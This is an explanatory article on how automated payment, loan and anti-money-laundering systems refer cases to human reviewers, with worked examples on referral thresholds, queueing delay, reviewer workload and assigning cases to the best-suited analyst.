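# Human review of automated financial decisions: queue design, presentation of evidence and reviewer workload

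## How automated financial decisions reach a human reviewer

Banks, lenders, insurers and payment companies leave most of their routine decisions to software. A program scores a card payment, a loan application or an insurance claim, compares the score with limits the firm has set, and approves or refuses. Cases the program does not settle go to employees (reviewers, analysts or investigators, depending on the firm), who work through them from a list called the review queue. Sending a case to a person is called a referral, and research papers also use the terms deferral and escalation.

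The share of cases that people review varies widely. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which people check 5% of purchases at online shops for fraud. Merchants surveyed for Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) said they screen 21% of orders by hand and decline 18% of those.

### One card payment

Stripe, a payment processor, uses a model to give a card payment a risk score from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a score of 75 or more is high risk, and Stripe blocks the payment by default. Payments scoring below 65 normally go through. Scores from 65 to 74 are elevated risk. Stripe also allows these payments by default, but a shop on a suitable plan can send them to its review queue. For a shop that does this, 65 is the referral threshold, the score at which payments start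 going to a person, and 65 to 74 is the review band, the range between automatic approval and automatic refusal. A referral threshold can also be an amount of money.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, writes the same arrangement with a fraud score S and two thresholds, a low one L and a high one H:

- approve if S ≤ L
- review if L < S < H
- block if S ≥ H

Each automatic action has its own error rate. For approval, it is Pr(fraud | S ≤ L), the share of payments approved without review that are fraudulent, and for blocking, it is Pr(legitimate | S ≥ H), the share of automatically blocked payments that are legitimate. Deng has the firm set a separate limit on each rate because the two errors cost different people different amounts.

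The cardholder's bank runs its own checks, and the customer may be the first person involved. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a bank that scores the payment, applies business rules and then sends the customer an alert. If the customer does not answer, the alert goes to a specialist. Alerts that the specialists have no time to review are dropped or sometimes added to a backlog.

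When the shop's reviewer opens the headphones order, the screen described in Stripe's *Review payments* shows the risk level, the amount and time, the customer and card details, some of the factors behind the score, and other payments from the same card, customer or internet address. The reviewer can approve the payment, refund it, or refund it and report fraud. Refunds are an option because the payment has usually gone through already, so the review has to happen between payment and delivery. Shops that ship goods already have time for this, but a shop that sells downloads would have to delay delivery. Some shops reserve the money and collect it later. Their reviewers can cancel the payment instead of refunding it, but Stripe's *Review uncaptured payments* warns that the reservation expires after a period that depends on the card brand and payment method.

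An override is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Reviewers can decide quickly. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) timed three professional analysts on payments from an online retailer's review band. The average time per case ranged from 43 to 60 seconds, depending on what the screen showed.

When a reviewer reports a payment as fraud, the card and email address go on the shop's block list and the payment becomes a training example for Stripe's models. If the reviewer approves a payment made with a stolen card, the correction comes later, when the cardholder notices the charge and disputes it. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about his work at Stripe, Manapat allowed about 60 days for disputes to come in before using a month's payments for training.

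### What a refused payment never shows

If the shop refuses the order, no dispute can follow, and nobody finds out whether it was fraud. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the firm's own decisions determine which outcomes it sees.

Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, uses invented figures to show how much fraud data can be lost before a model is retrained. Of 10,000 frauds, the network declines 4,000, whose outcomes are lost. Cardholders or banks never report another 2,000. Reports on 1,500 arrive too late for the next round of training, and about 200 of the remaining 2,500 carry the wrong label. The next model is trained on about 2,300 correctly labelled frauds, mostly ones that are easy to notice and quick to report.

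One remedy is to let some suspicious payments through on purpose. In Manapat's example, also invented, 100,000 of a million payments score above the blocking threshold. The firm releases 5% of them at random, and 4,000 of those 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below the threshold and went through as usual. The model therefore catches roughly 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%, a figure the firm could not have estimated without the release. Because this lets real fraud through, Manapat would release many payments just above the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and almost none with scores near 100.

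Firms have the same difficulty detecting reviewers' mistakes. If a reviewer approves a fraudulent order, a dispute may expose the mistake some weeks later, but if a reviewer refuses an honest customer, the firm learns of it only if the customer complains. In Visa's survey, 65% of merchants put their rate of wrongly refused orders between 2% and 10%, but most of these figures can hardly be more than informed guesses. A firm can check how good its reviewers are by placing seeded test cases in the queue, which have known answers and look like all the other cases.

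### Money laundering, loans and AI agents

Card fraud has a victim who can spot it on a bank statement, but money laundering usually has nobody who will report it. Monitoring software raises an alert on a pattern of transactions, and in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) an analyst then decides whether the pattern has an innocent explanation, needs further watching or should be fully investigated. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the US bank examiners' manual, follows a case from the alert through alert handling, the decision whether to report it to the authorities, the filing and later monitoring. According to the accounting firm KPMG's summary of the US guidance, the first report is due within 30 days of the bank detecting the facts. *AMLgentex* (2025), a research tool for simulating laundering data, is based on the observation that banks rarely learn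 the outcomes of reported cases promptly, if at all, and that investigators sometimes flag a transaction merely out of caution. The labels used to train the next model therefore partly reflect the investigators' habits.

A loan officer can usually take longer than a card reviewer and can ask the applicant for documents. Repayment shows whether an approval was right, but only after months or years, and only for loans the lender made. Credit modellers use reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved.

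When a payment is proposed by an AI agent, a program built on a language model that plans steps and operates other software, the reviewer also has to check whether the agent was entitled to propose it. A mandate is the recorded authority under which a person or agent may act, including its limits and period of validity. The time available for review depends on the payment system. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, under which a bank may hold a suspicious transfer for only 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. If nobody has decided by then, the transfer settles and the bank cannot reverse it. In 2025 the official recovery procedure returned 9% of the value in accepted fraud claims.

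| Case | Time to decide | If a bad case gets through | If a good case is stopped | Does the truth come out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Seconds for the software; until delivery for the reviewer | Loss of goods and money | Lost sale, annoyed customer | Often, after weeks, if approved |
| Money-laundering alert | Days to weeks | Crime continues; trouble with regulators | Needless investigation of a customer | Rarely |
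| Loan application | Often days | Unpaid debt | Applicant without credit, lender without interest | Over months or years, if granted |
| Payment proposed by an agent | From minutes on an instant system to days | Money gone, perhaps for good | Late or missing payment | Breach of mandate: from the records. Whether a refused payment would have turned out well: no |

### The evidence record

In all four cases the reviewer works from an evidence record: the stored facts, rules, scores, sources and authority behind a proposed decision. Its usual parts are

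- the case itself, with amount, parties, dates and the action proposed;
- the reason for referral, meaning the rule or score that triggered it and the threshold then in force;
- the surrounding history, such as earlier transactions and linked accounts;
- the policy that applies, in the version valid that day;
- the source of each fact, including whatever other systems returned when the software queried them;
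- the authority for the action, and the name and decision of whoever approved it.

Explaining an automated decision later may require a record of the model version and threshold used. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, reports an experiment on credit data in which a routine model update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the policy threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could neither reproduce nor explain the earlier refusal. Cases that reviewers close without action may be less fully documented. US guidance circulated by NCUA (2025), the credit-union regulator, confirms that an institution has no duty to document a decision not to report suspicious activity, and that a short statement is usually enough if it chooses to document one.

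### How far the software may go alone

Han distinguishes four levels of automation, illustrated here with a loan application. At the first, *assist*, the software fetches the applicant's credit data and a person does the rest. At *recommend*, it proposes terms. At *act with approval*, it issues the loan after a person agrees to the terms. At *act autonomously*, it approves, refuses or sets the price itself.

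A single system can operate at several levels of automation at once. The card system above acts autonomously on low and high scores and refers payments with scores in between to a reviewer. If one of those payments has already gone through when the reviewer opens it, the decision was autonomous and the review is a later check, even if the firm labels it differently.

Offices used *act with approval* long before they had AI. Under two-person approval, also known as maker-checker or the four-eyes principle, one employee enters a payment and a different employee must release it. Theft then requires two people, and typing errors get a second look. The protection depends on the second employee checking each payment, and on the first entering payments no faster than the second can check them. When software replaces the first employee, the pace is no longer limited by how fast a person can enter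 payments.

Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026), a post whose author works with the invoice-software firm PredictAP, describes accounts departments where software predicts the supplier and account codes on an invoice and clerks approve or correct them. PredictAP retrains its models every day on the corrections, so a clerk who approves a wrong code also trains the models to predict it.

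### A day with 5,000 referrals

In a simplified example, an invented payment company handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of bad cases in a stream, is 0.1%. The company's model refers 5,000 payments to reviewers, 500 of them fraudulent, and approves the rest. The base rate in the queue is 10%, a hundred times higher, but nine out of ten payments there are still legitimate. This doesn't mean the model is bad. It flagged less than 0.5% of legitimate payments (4,500 of 999,000), but there are so many of them that they make up most of the queue.

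A false alarm is a good case that the software flags or a reviewer stops, and a miss is a bad case that is let through. The software has produced 4,500 false alarms and 500 misses before human review begins. If reviewers then catch 80% of the frauds they see and wrongly refuse 5% of the honest payments, they stop 400 frauds and 225 honest payments, and miss 100 frauds. Including the 500 frauds the software missed, the company has stopped 40% of its fraud. The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of review quality, because a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right in 90% of cases.

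At 5 minutes a case, the queue takes 25,000 minutes, or about 417 hours, which requires 60 reviewers with 7 productive hours each. They would spend 99% of their available working time on cases (their utilisation), leaving almost no spare capacity for a busy hour. If a case took one minute, close to the slowest average that Jesus and colleagues measured, 12 reviewers would be enough.

Moving the referral threshold changes all of this at once. The first and last rows below are again invented, and they assume that the model ranks payments sensibly, so that each step down the scores finds less fraud than the one before.

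| Threshold | Referred | Frauds among them | Base rate in queue | Frauds approved unseen | Hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 2,500 | 400 | 16% | 600 | 208 | 30 |
| As above | 5,000 | 500 | 10% | 500 | 417 | 60 |
| Lower | 10,000 | 650 | 6.5% | 350 | 833 | 120 |

Between the middle row and the last, the company hires 60 more people so that reviewers see 150 more frauds a day, or two or three for each new employee. Whether that pays depends on the size of the frauds and on whether reviewers still catch 80% of them, as assumed in the table, when bad cases are rarer and the queue is longer.

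A firm that designs a queue therefore needs evidence on what to show the reviewer, how much to send and what to automate. What the screen shows may raise or lower the 80%. Displaying a score can save time but can also cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. How much to send depends partly on staffing, though the FFIEC tells US examiners that banks should not tailor the number of money-laundering alerts solely to the staff available.

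It is difficult to decide from data which cases to automate, because past records alone can never certify the software's current error rate, as Deng proves. The labels for today's automatic decisions have not arrived, so the firm's records would be the same whether those decisions were all correct or all wrong. The firm has to add an assumption about how quickly risk changes and keep checking a random sample of the cases that the software decides alone. Those checks take up reviewers' hours that the automation was meant to save.

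## How review volume, delay and the referral threshold depend on each other

The staffing table above shows how many reviewers each threshold requires, but not how long a case waits for review. The wait depends mainly on utilisation. Even a team with enough hours for all its cases will have a queue, because cases arrive irregularly, some take much longer than others, and reviewers can't use idle time from a quiet period to handle cases that arrive later.

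### The waiting-time formula

Queueing theory has an exact formula for the mean wait when cases arrive at random and a single reviewer takes them in order. It dates from the early 1930s and carries the names of Pollaczek and Khinchine. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, write it as a product of three factors:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × E[S]

W is the mean time a case waits before its review begins.

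- ρ is utilisation, here the number of cases arriving per minute times the mean review time. The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) is 1 at 50% utilisation, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. At 100% the formula has no finite value and the backlog grows without limit.
- c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. If every review takes equally long, c² is 0 and the middle factor is one half. If review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, c² is 1 and so is the factor.
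- E[S] is the mean review time.

With exponentially distributed reviews averaging 5 minutes, the mean wait at 80% utilisation is (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × 5 = 20 minutes. It rises to 45 minutes at 90% and 95 minutes at 95%. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer handles about 77 cases at 80% utilisation and about 91 at 95%. A slightly lower referral threshold could easily add those 14 cases, which would make the wait almost five times as long.

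Many cases can also be late even when the mean wait is within the limit. At 80% utilisation the mean wait is 20 minutes, but about 24% of cases would wait longer than the 30-minute daytime limit for holding a Pix transfer.

### When faster reviews lengthen the queue

Software that prepares a case for the reviewer can reduce the average time spent on it and still make the queue longer. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the reviewer spends a time r checking what the software produced. With probability p an error escapes the check, and the same team then spends a time R putting it right. The mean work per case is r + p·E[R]. The wait, however, depends on the mean of the squared times, as another way of writing the same formula makes visible:

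W = λ·E[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)), with E[S²] = r² + 2rp·E[R] + p·E[R²]

Here λ is the number of arrivals per minute. Squaring gives a rare long job far more weight than it has in the average.

Suppose the reviewer at 80% utilisation, who receives 0.16 cases a minute, gets an assistant that cuts each review to 2 minutes, but in 3% of cases an error gets through and requires 60 minutes of rework. Mean work per case falls from 5 minutes to 3.8, and utilisation falls to 61%. But E[S²] rises from 50 to 119.2, with 108 of that from the rework, so the mean wait rises from 20 minutes to about 24. The model counts the check and the rework as one unbroken job, which makes little difference, since the wait would still be about 23 minutes if the rework came back later as a separate case.

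The effect reverses when the unassisted reviewer is close to full capacity:

| Cases per minute | Utilisation, unassisted | Mean wait, unassisted | Utilisation, assisted | Mean wait, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50% | 5 min | 38% | 10 min |
| 0.16 | 80% | 20 min | 61% | 24 min |
| 0.18 | 90% | 45 min | 68% | 34 min |
| 0.19 | 95% | 95 min | 72% | 41 min |
| 0.22 | 110% | grows without limit | 84% | 80 min |

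In this example the two waits are equal at about 0.17 cases a minute, or 85% utilisation without assistance. In Bartolucci and Vivo's own example, with tasks of about an hour, they are equal at 76% utilisation.

At 0.16 cases a minute, the assistant reduces total work if fewer than 5% of cases come back because of escaped errors, but it shortens the wait only if fewer than about 2.7% do. Between those two figures, a manager who watches average handling time would see an improvement while customers waited longer. If another department handles the disputes, that rework is also missing from the review team's figures.

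The last row of the table shows a case in which assistance stops an overloaded team's backlog from growing. Checking plus expected rework must take less time than an unassisted review, and enough cases must go through the assistant. At 0.22 cases a minute, unassisted work would require 1.1 minutes of review per minute, 0.1 more than the team can supply. Each assisted case saves 1.2 minutes, so the assistant must handle more than 0.1/(0.22 × 1.2), or 38%, of the cases to stop the backlog from growing. The time the software takes to produce its draft does not affect this threshold.

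### Why busy reviewers check less

So far the time spent on a check has been fixed. Bartolucci and Vivo also work out how long a check should last when other cases are waiting. After a first look, the reviewer thinks the case contains an error with probability π. Missing the error would cost K, and each further minute of checking reduces the remaining risk at a rate κ. A minute spent on this case also delays everyone behind it, at a cost θ. The total cost of checking for r minutes is

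θr + Kπe^(−κr)

If π is below θ/(κK), it is best not to check. Above that cutoff, the best checking time is (1/κ)·ln(κKπ/θ). A longer queue raises θ, which raises the cutoff and shortens every check still above it.

In the paper's numerical example, the number of arrivals stays the same but risky drafts become more common. Checking takes longer, the queue becomes more congested, and the error probability above which reviewers check a draft rises from 11% to 33%. Reviewers then pass a draft with a 30% chance of being wrong without checking it, even though such drafts are now more common.

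This result assumes that reviewers minimise total cost, including the cost of delay to other cases, and it doesn't depend on tiredness or automation bias. Real reviewers may or may not weigh costs this way (records of how queue workers behave come later). Still, the result is a reason to doubt any staffing plan that assumes a constant catch rate, like the 80% in the earlier table of thresholds. That figure is more plausible if the firm hires the extra 60 people.

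### A threshold that rises with the backlog

Referral software can also account for the harm caused by delay. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies harmful posts on social platforms, where the band of scores sent for review is commonly fixed. A fixed band refers too many cases when volume is high and too few when reviewers are idle. It can also refer the wrong cases, because review isn't always most useful for those with middling scores.

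Their rule starts with the firm's expected loss from the better of the two automatic decisions. It refers the case to a reviewer only if a weighted version of that loss exceeds the number of similar cases already waiting. To apply this to payments, suppose that refusing an honest customer costs $30. For a $200 payment with a 10% chance of fraud, approval has an expected loss of $20 and refusal one of $27, so a perfect review would save $20. For a $600 payment with a 4% chance of fraud, the expected losses are $24 and $28.80, so a perfect review would save $24. The second payment has a lower fraud score, but reviewing it would save more. If the queue is long, the rule might not refer either payment.

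Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, derive the threshold that minimises the long-run cost of errors, reviews and delay together. Cases arrive at random, each with a risk score s. The model is in some state of reliability m, which changes from time to time, for instance when fraudsters change their methods. Leaving a case to the software costs c(s, m) on average, and this cost rises with the score. A review has a fixed cost f and adds one case to the n already with the reviewers. If V(n, m) is the lowest expected future cost from that position, the software should refer the case when

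c(s, m) ≥ f + V(n + 1, m) − V(n, m)

The difference between the two V terms is the cost that one more case imposes on the rest of the queue. Wang and Rachev show that this cost never falls as the queue grows, provided each extra waiting case costs at least as much as the one before. The best threshold therefore rises with the backlog, so the software decides some cases alone that it would have referred if the queue were shorter.

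A less reliable model has two opposite effects on the threshold. Each automatic decision becomes riskier, which is a reason to refer more cases. But if the problem is likely to last, many more referrals will follow, so places in the queue become more valuable, which is a reason to refer fewer. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls if, at every score and every queue length, the increase in risk is at least as large as the increase in the value of a place. This condition is hard to meet, even in their own simulation. There, the cost of an automatic decision for a case with score s doubles from 50s² to 100s². At a score of zero the cost doesn't increase, so the condition holds only if unreliability never makes a place in the queue more valuable. The simulated threshold fell anyway, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, the case for referring more when the model gets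 worse is less secure than the case for referring less when the queue gets longer.

The simulation is weak evidence for how much a moving threshold saves. The best moving threshold reportedly costs 55% less than the best fixed one. However, the stated capacity of 7.5 cases a minute is wrong, since five reviewers handling 1.2 cases a minute each can handle 6. The fixed threshold also looks badly chosen. It left an average of only 0.22 cases under review or waiting, so it must have referred about 3% of arrivals. With the paper's parameters, a fixed threshold of 0.3 would refer 42% of cases, keep the reviewers busy 70% of the time and cost about 23 a minute, less than the 26 reported for the supposedly optimal policy.

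The Pix simulator by Zeimarani and colleagues is a better test for payments. It compares two rules. The first sends transfers above a fixed score to analysts and blocks those above a higher score. The second raises its referral threshold as the queue lengthens and lets only analysts refuse transfers.

| | Six analysts, fixed rule | Six analysts, queue-aware rule | Three analysts, fixed rule | Three analysts, queue-aware rule |
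|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of fraudulent transfers lost | 12% | 22% | 32% | 31% |
| Value caught before the victim's transfer settled | 57% | 52% | 24% | 40% |
| Referrals that expired without review | 2% | 1% | 77% | 12% |

With a full team, the fixed rule performs better than the queue-aware rule, largely because its automatic blocks take up no analyst time. With half the team, this advantage disappears. The queue-aware rule appeared better in the first runs with four analysts, but ten new runs did not confirm this.

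The two rules differ in their use of automatic blocks as well as in their response to the queue, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a moving threshold. Total losses are also a poor guide for a single bank. With three analysts, the fixed rule made up for its low catch rate by stopping the fraudsters' onward transfers, which it could do because every bank in the simulator applies the same rule. The middle row is more relevant to a bank acting alone, and the queue-aware rule does much better there. The analysts' speed and accuracy are assumptions throughout.

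A moving threshold also works only if the scores separate the cases near the top. When Zeimarani and colleagues made the scores noisy enough, many transfers bunched at the maximum score. The queue-aware threshold then reached its ceiling of 0.999 and could no longer reduce referrals, about 99% of which expired.

### The conflict with a fixed safety threshold

Many firms want a limit that doesn't depend on how busy they are. For example, a policy might require a person to review every payment scoring 65 or more. The cost-minimising threshold might be 60 on a quiet day, which satisfies the policy, but 70 on a busy day, when payments scoring 65 to 69 would go through without review. The optimisation trades errors against delay, and a safety limit restricts how far it can do so. Deng's limit on the share of fraud among automatically approved payments is a safety limit, as is any rule that a regulator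 or a bank's board sets in terms of risk.

A firm can combine the two by letting the threshold move only on the safe side of the limit, a version Wang and Rachev also analyse. The limit implies a minimum number of referrals for each state of the model. If the average of these minimums, weighted by how often each state occurs, is more than the reviewers can handle, no policy can both meet the safety standard and keep the queue from growing indefinitely.

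The invented payment company from the previous section has 60 reviewers, who can handle 5,040 cases a day. Suppose its standard requires 4,000 referrals on a normal day and 10,000 on a bad day, when the model has become unreliable. If one day in five is bad, the average is 5,200, which is more than the reviewers can handle, and adjusting the threshold cannot help. If one day in ten is bad, the average is 4,600, which is within the limit. But a single bad day still leaves nearly 5,000 cases unreviewed, and the team needs about five normal days to clear them because it can take only 1,040 extra cases a day. The theorem means the queue will be finite, but it may still be far too long for a shop waiting to send out an order.

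*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats the referral rule and the number of staff as one decision. It also requires comparing the expected wait for review with the time in which someone can still undo the action. If the wait is longer, review comes too late even when utilisation is below 100%. The remaining choices are to add reviewers, refer fewer cases, ban that type of action outright, or refuse an action whenever nobody can review it in time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the firm would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

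All of these keep the safety limit in place but shift the harm elsewhere. When unreviewed cases are refused by default, a backlog causes false alarms, and honest customers are turned away because there are too few reviewers. Under the Pix rules, payments settle by default, so a backlog leads to missed fraud. Compliance teams have less freedom than either, because US examiners object when staffing alone determines the number of money-laundering alerts. A later section describes what happened at banks that set alert volumes this way.

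### Which case to review next

Someone has to decide the order in which queued cases are reviewed. First come, first served is simple and looks fair, but it gives a stolen account that is being emptied the same priority as a query that could wait for days.

*Scheduling with Service-Time Information* (2021) defines the standard alternative, the cμ rule, where c is the cost of keeping a case waiting for one unit of time and μ is the review rate, or one divided by the mean review time. The reviewer takes the case with the largest c × μ first. The reason is clear from swapping two neighbouring cases, A and B. If A goes first, B waits for the length of A's review, at a cost of c(B) × time(A). If B goes first, the cost is c(A) × time(B). A should therefore go first when c(A)/time(A) is larger than c(B)/time(B). This means a risky case that takes very long to review can rightly come after a less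 risky one that takes two minutes.

A high risk score doesn't by itself make a case urgent. If the bank has already frozen the account, waiting another hour may do little harm, even if the fraud is certain. A rule for ordering the queue should therefore use the expected harm from delay, which the software has to predict from a classification that may be wrong.

Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, show that it is a mistake to take the predicted class at face value. Their corrected rule uses the classifier's known error rates to work out which true classes lie behind each label, and averages the costs of delay accordingly. An invented example with three kinds of case shows the difference:

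| True kind of case | Cost of delay per minute | Review time | Cost ÷ time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account takeover | $12 | 10 min | 1.20 |
| Disputed refund | $3 | 4 min | 0.75 |
| Ordinary payment | $0.50 | 5 min | 0.10 |

By these figures, takeovers come first. But suppose that only 20% of the cases labelled "takeover" are takeovers and the rest are ordinary payments, which can easily happen when takeovers are rare. The average cost of delay under that label is then 0.2 × $12 + 0.8 × $0.50 = $2.80 a minute. Dividing this by the average review time of 6 minutes gives an index of 0.47. If the "disputed refund" label is reliable, refunds should then go first.

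In the full version, the cost per minute also rises as a case waits, so older cases move up the queue. Lee and colleagues prove that their rule is close to the best possible when the team is near full capacity. In a simulation with ten classes of online comments, the rule also beat the best of 672 configurations of a reinforcement-learning system. They also recommend choosing a classifier by the queueing cost it leads to, because two equally accurate classifiers can confuse different classes and produce quite different delays.

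The proof requires each additional minute of delay to cost more than the last. A payment with a deadline doesn't meet this requirement, because waiting adds no further cost once the transfer has settled and can't be recalled. Cases that no one can reach in time should not be assigned to the next free reviewer, but the rule as it stands doesn't exclude them.

### One shared queue or several

All of the waiting times so far are for a single reviewer. When several share a queue, waits are much shorter at the same utilisation, because nobody sits idle while a case waits for a colleague. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, uses the standard formula for this, known as Erlang C. For N identical reviewers with exponentially distributed review times, the probability that a case has to wait at all is

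C = A / (A + Σ aᵏ/k!), summed from k = 0 to N − 1, with A = (aᴺ/N!) / (1 − ρ)

where a is the arrival rate divided by one reviewer's rate μ. The mean wait is C/(Nμ − λ).

With 5-minute reviews at 80% utilisation, cases wait 20 minutes on average if each reviewer has a separate queue. With the same staff and workload, the mean wait falls to 9 minutes if two reviewers share a queue, about 3 minutes if five share one, and 1 minute if ten share one.

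Large teams can therefore run at a utilisation that would overwhelm a single reviewer. The 60 reviewers in the previous section had a utilisation of 99%. If they share one queue, the mean wait settles at roughly 10 minutes, compared with more than ten hours for one reviewer at the same utilisation. But the team can handle only 40 more cases a day, and random variation alone moves the daily total by about 70 in either direction. A threshold change that adds 1% to referrals puts the team permanently over capacity.

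Pooling works best when reviews take similar amounts of time. If two-minute card checks share a queue with hour-long investigations, c² rises and the short cases wait behind the long ones. A separate queue for every type of case is also wasteful, and Lykouris and Weng suggest grouping types that take about equally long to review. Lee and colleagues describe another reason some platforms keep queues separate: they assign posts to individual moderators at random so that everyone gets a fair share of the unpleasant ones, but posts wait longer because each queue has only one moderator. Pooling also assumes that any reviewer can take any case, and the next section drops that assumption.

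### What real fraud and compliance teams break

Arrivals are rarely as random as the formulas require. Fraud cases cluster during attacks, and a monitoring system that runs overnight delivers a whole day's alerts at once. Bartolucci and Vivo give Kingman's approximation for bursty arrivals, which replaces (1 + c²)/2 with (b + c²)/2. Here b measures how uneven the gaps between arrivals are, and it equals 1 when arrivals are random. With b = 4, the wait at 80% utilisation is about 50 minutes instead of 20.

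Daily averages can hide the same problem on a larger scale, because a team with enough hours over the whole day can still be overloaded every afternoon. In the Pix simulator, 52% of the fixed rule's referrals expired when the analysts' hours were spread evenly over the day. When Zeimarani and colleagues scheduled the same number of hours to follow the arrivals, 2% expired. Most threshold changes could not achieve as large an improvement, and rescheduling needs no new model. How much a real bank would gain depends on how well its shifts already match arrivals.

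Wang and Rachev, like Lykouris and Weng, assume that reviewers are always right. The analysts in the Pix simulator refuse 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of scams in which the victim authorised the payment. For cases that reviewers often get wrong, a referral is worth less than the formulas imply, and the threshold should be higher. If accuracy also falls as the queue grows, referring more cases when the model gets worse could overload the reviewers meant to compensate for it. Wang and Rachev leave this to future work.

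Bartolucci and Vivo point out that a predictable cutoff invites attacks just below it, and they suggest making some checks random. A threshold that rises with the backlog seems even easier to exploit, because an attacker could flood the queue with worthless suspicious payments, wait for the threshold to rise, and then send the real fraud through below it. A hard upper limit on the threshold would also help here.

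In compliance work, the inputs to these rules are the least certain part. Every rule above depends on how often a case with a given score is bad, which banks rarely find out. *Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?* (2026) tests money-laundering queues on a public cryptocurrency dataset in which about 66% of the accounts in the test period have no known status. The optimal threshold depends on both the waiting time and the cost of leaving a case to the software. For a queue like that, a bank can calculate the waiting time quite well but can only guess at the cost.

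## Choosing which cases go to which reviewer

When reviewers share a queue, each case goes to whoever is free, even if someone else would be better at judging it. Some fraud analysts make fewer mistakes than others, and, as Leitão and colleagues point out, analysts may also specialise in particular fraud patterns. Software that can predict which reviewers will get which cases wrong can use the predictions to decide whether to refer a case, and to whom.

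### Comparing the software's errors with the reviewer's

The simplest referral rule sends people the cases the model is least certain about, but it ignores how likely the reviewer is to decide them correctly. If a forged application is good enough to fool both the model and the analyst, the review takes up time and changes nothing. The analyst would be more useful on a case where the model is fairly confident but a person can see something that isn't in its data. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues proposed *learning to defer*, which takes the reviewer's accuracy into account. A model estimates how likely the software and a given reviewer are to err on each case, and the system refers the case only if the reviewer is more likely to be right.

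The same idea works for a team. If every error costs the same, the software should decide when it is likelier to be right than any of the reviewers, and otherwise the case should go to the reviewer with the best chance. In fraud work a miss usually costs much more than a false alarm. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, therefore minimise

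average cost = (λ × false alarms + misses) / number of cases

where λ is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Their main value for λ is 0.057, so one miss costs as much as about 18 false alarms.

For a single case with fraud probability p, approval has an expected cost of p and refusal one of λ(1 − p). A reviewer who refuses a share a of honest cases like this one and approves a share b of the fraudulent ones has an expected cost of λ(1 − p)a + pb. Unequal costs can reverse the choice of reviewer, as in this invented example with p = 10%:

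| Who decides | Honest cases refused | Frauds approved | Share of decisions that are wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, approving | 0% | 100% | 10% | 0.100 |
| Software, refusing | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.051 |
| Strict reviewer | 20% | 30% | 21% | 0.040 |
| Lenient reviewer | 5% | 50% | 9.5% | 0.053 |

The case should go to the strict reviewer, even though the lenient one makes fewer than half as many errors. If the strict reviewer is away, automatic refusal is slightly better than sending the case to the lenient one.

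### Why the best reviewer shouldn't get every case

The rule described so far assigns each case separately, so an analyst who is better than the software and all the other analysts on every kind of case would receive every case. Madras and colleagues added a fixed penalty for each referral, which reduces the total number of referrals, but one analyst could still receive more cases than they can review in a working day.

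In a hypothetical queue of 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones, two reviewers can each handle 50 cases. The senior reviewer errs on 2% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones, and the junior reviewer errs on 4% and 30%.

| Assignment | Senior's expected errors | Junior's expected errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior takes the hard cases | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Each takes 25 of both kinds | 3 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
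| Senior takes the easy cases | 1 | 15 | 16 |

The senior is better at both kinds of case, by 2 percentage points on easy cases and 20 points on hard ones. Each time the senior gives the other reviewer an easy case in exchange for a hard one, the expected number of errors falls by 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. Fifty swaps therefore remove nine errors, reducing the total from 16 to 7. The senior has what economists call a comparative advantage on hard cases. When capacity is limited, the best assignment depends on the size of the gaps between reviewers on each kind of case, and the software has to compare cases before assigning them.

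The best assignment also makes the senior look worse, with five errors to the junior's two. Alves and colleagues warn that firms which routinely evaluate analysts could penalise the good ones. They suggest regularly giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new data for the error model.

### How DeCCaF assigns a batch

Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection firm Feedzai, call their method DeCCaF, for "deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework". Earlier methods for teams generally needed every reviewer's decision on every training case. If nine analysts all reviewed the same cases, the team would get through only a ninth as many. DeCCaF needs one decision per case, which is what an ordinary queue produces. It works as follows:

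1. The firm collects past cases with their features, the true outcome, one reviewer's decision and the reviewer's identity.
2. A classifier learns to estimate the probability of fraud.
3. A second model learns to estimate the probability that a given reviewer will decide a given case correctly. There is one such model for the whole team, with the reviewer's identity as an input, so it can learn from everyone's decisions which cases are hard and still adjust for individuals.
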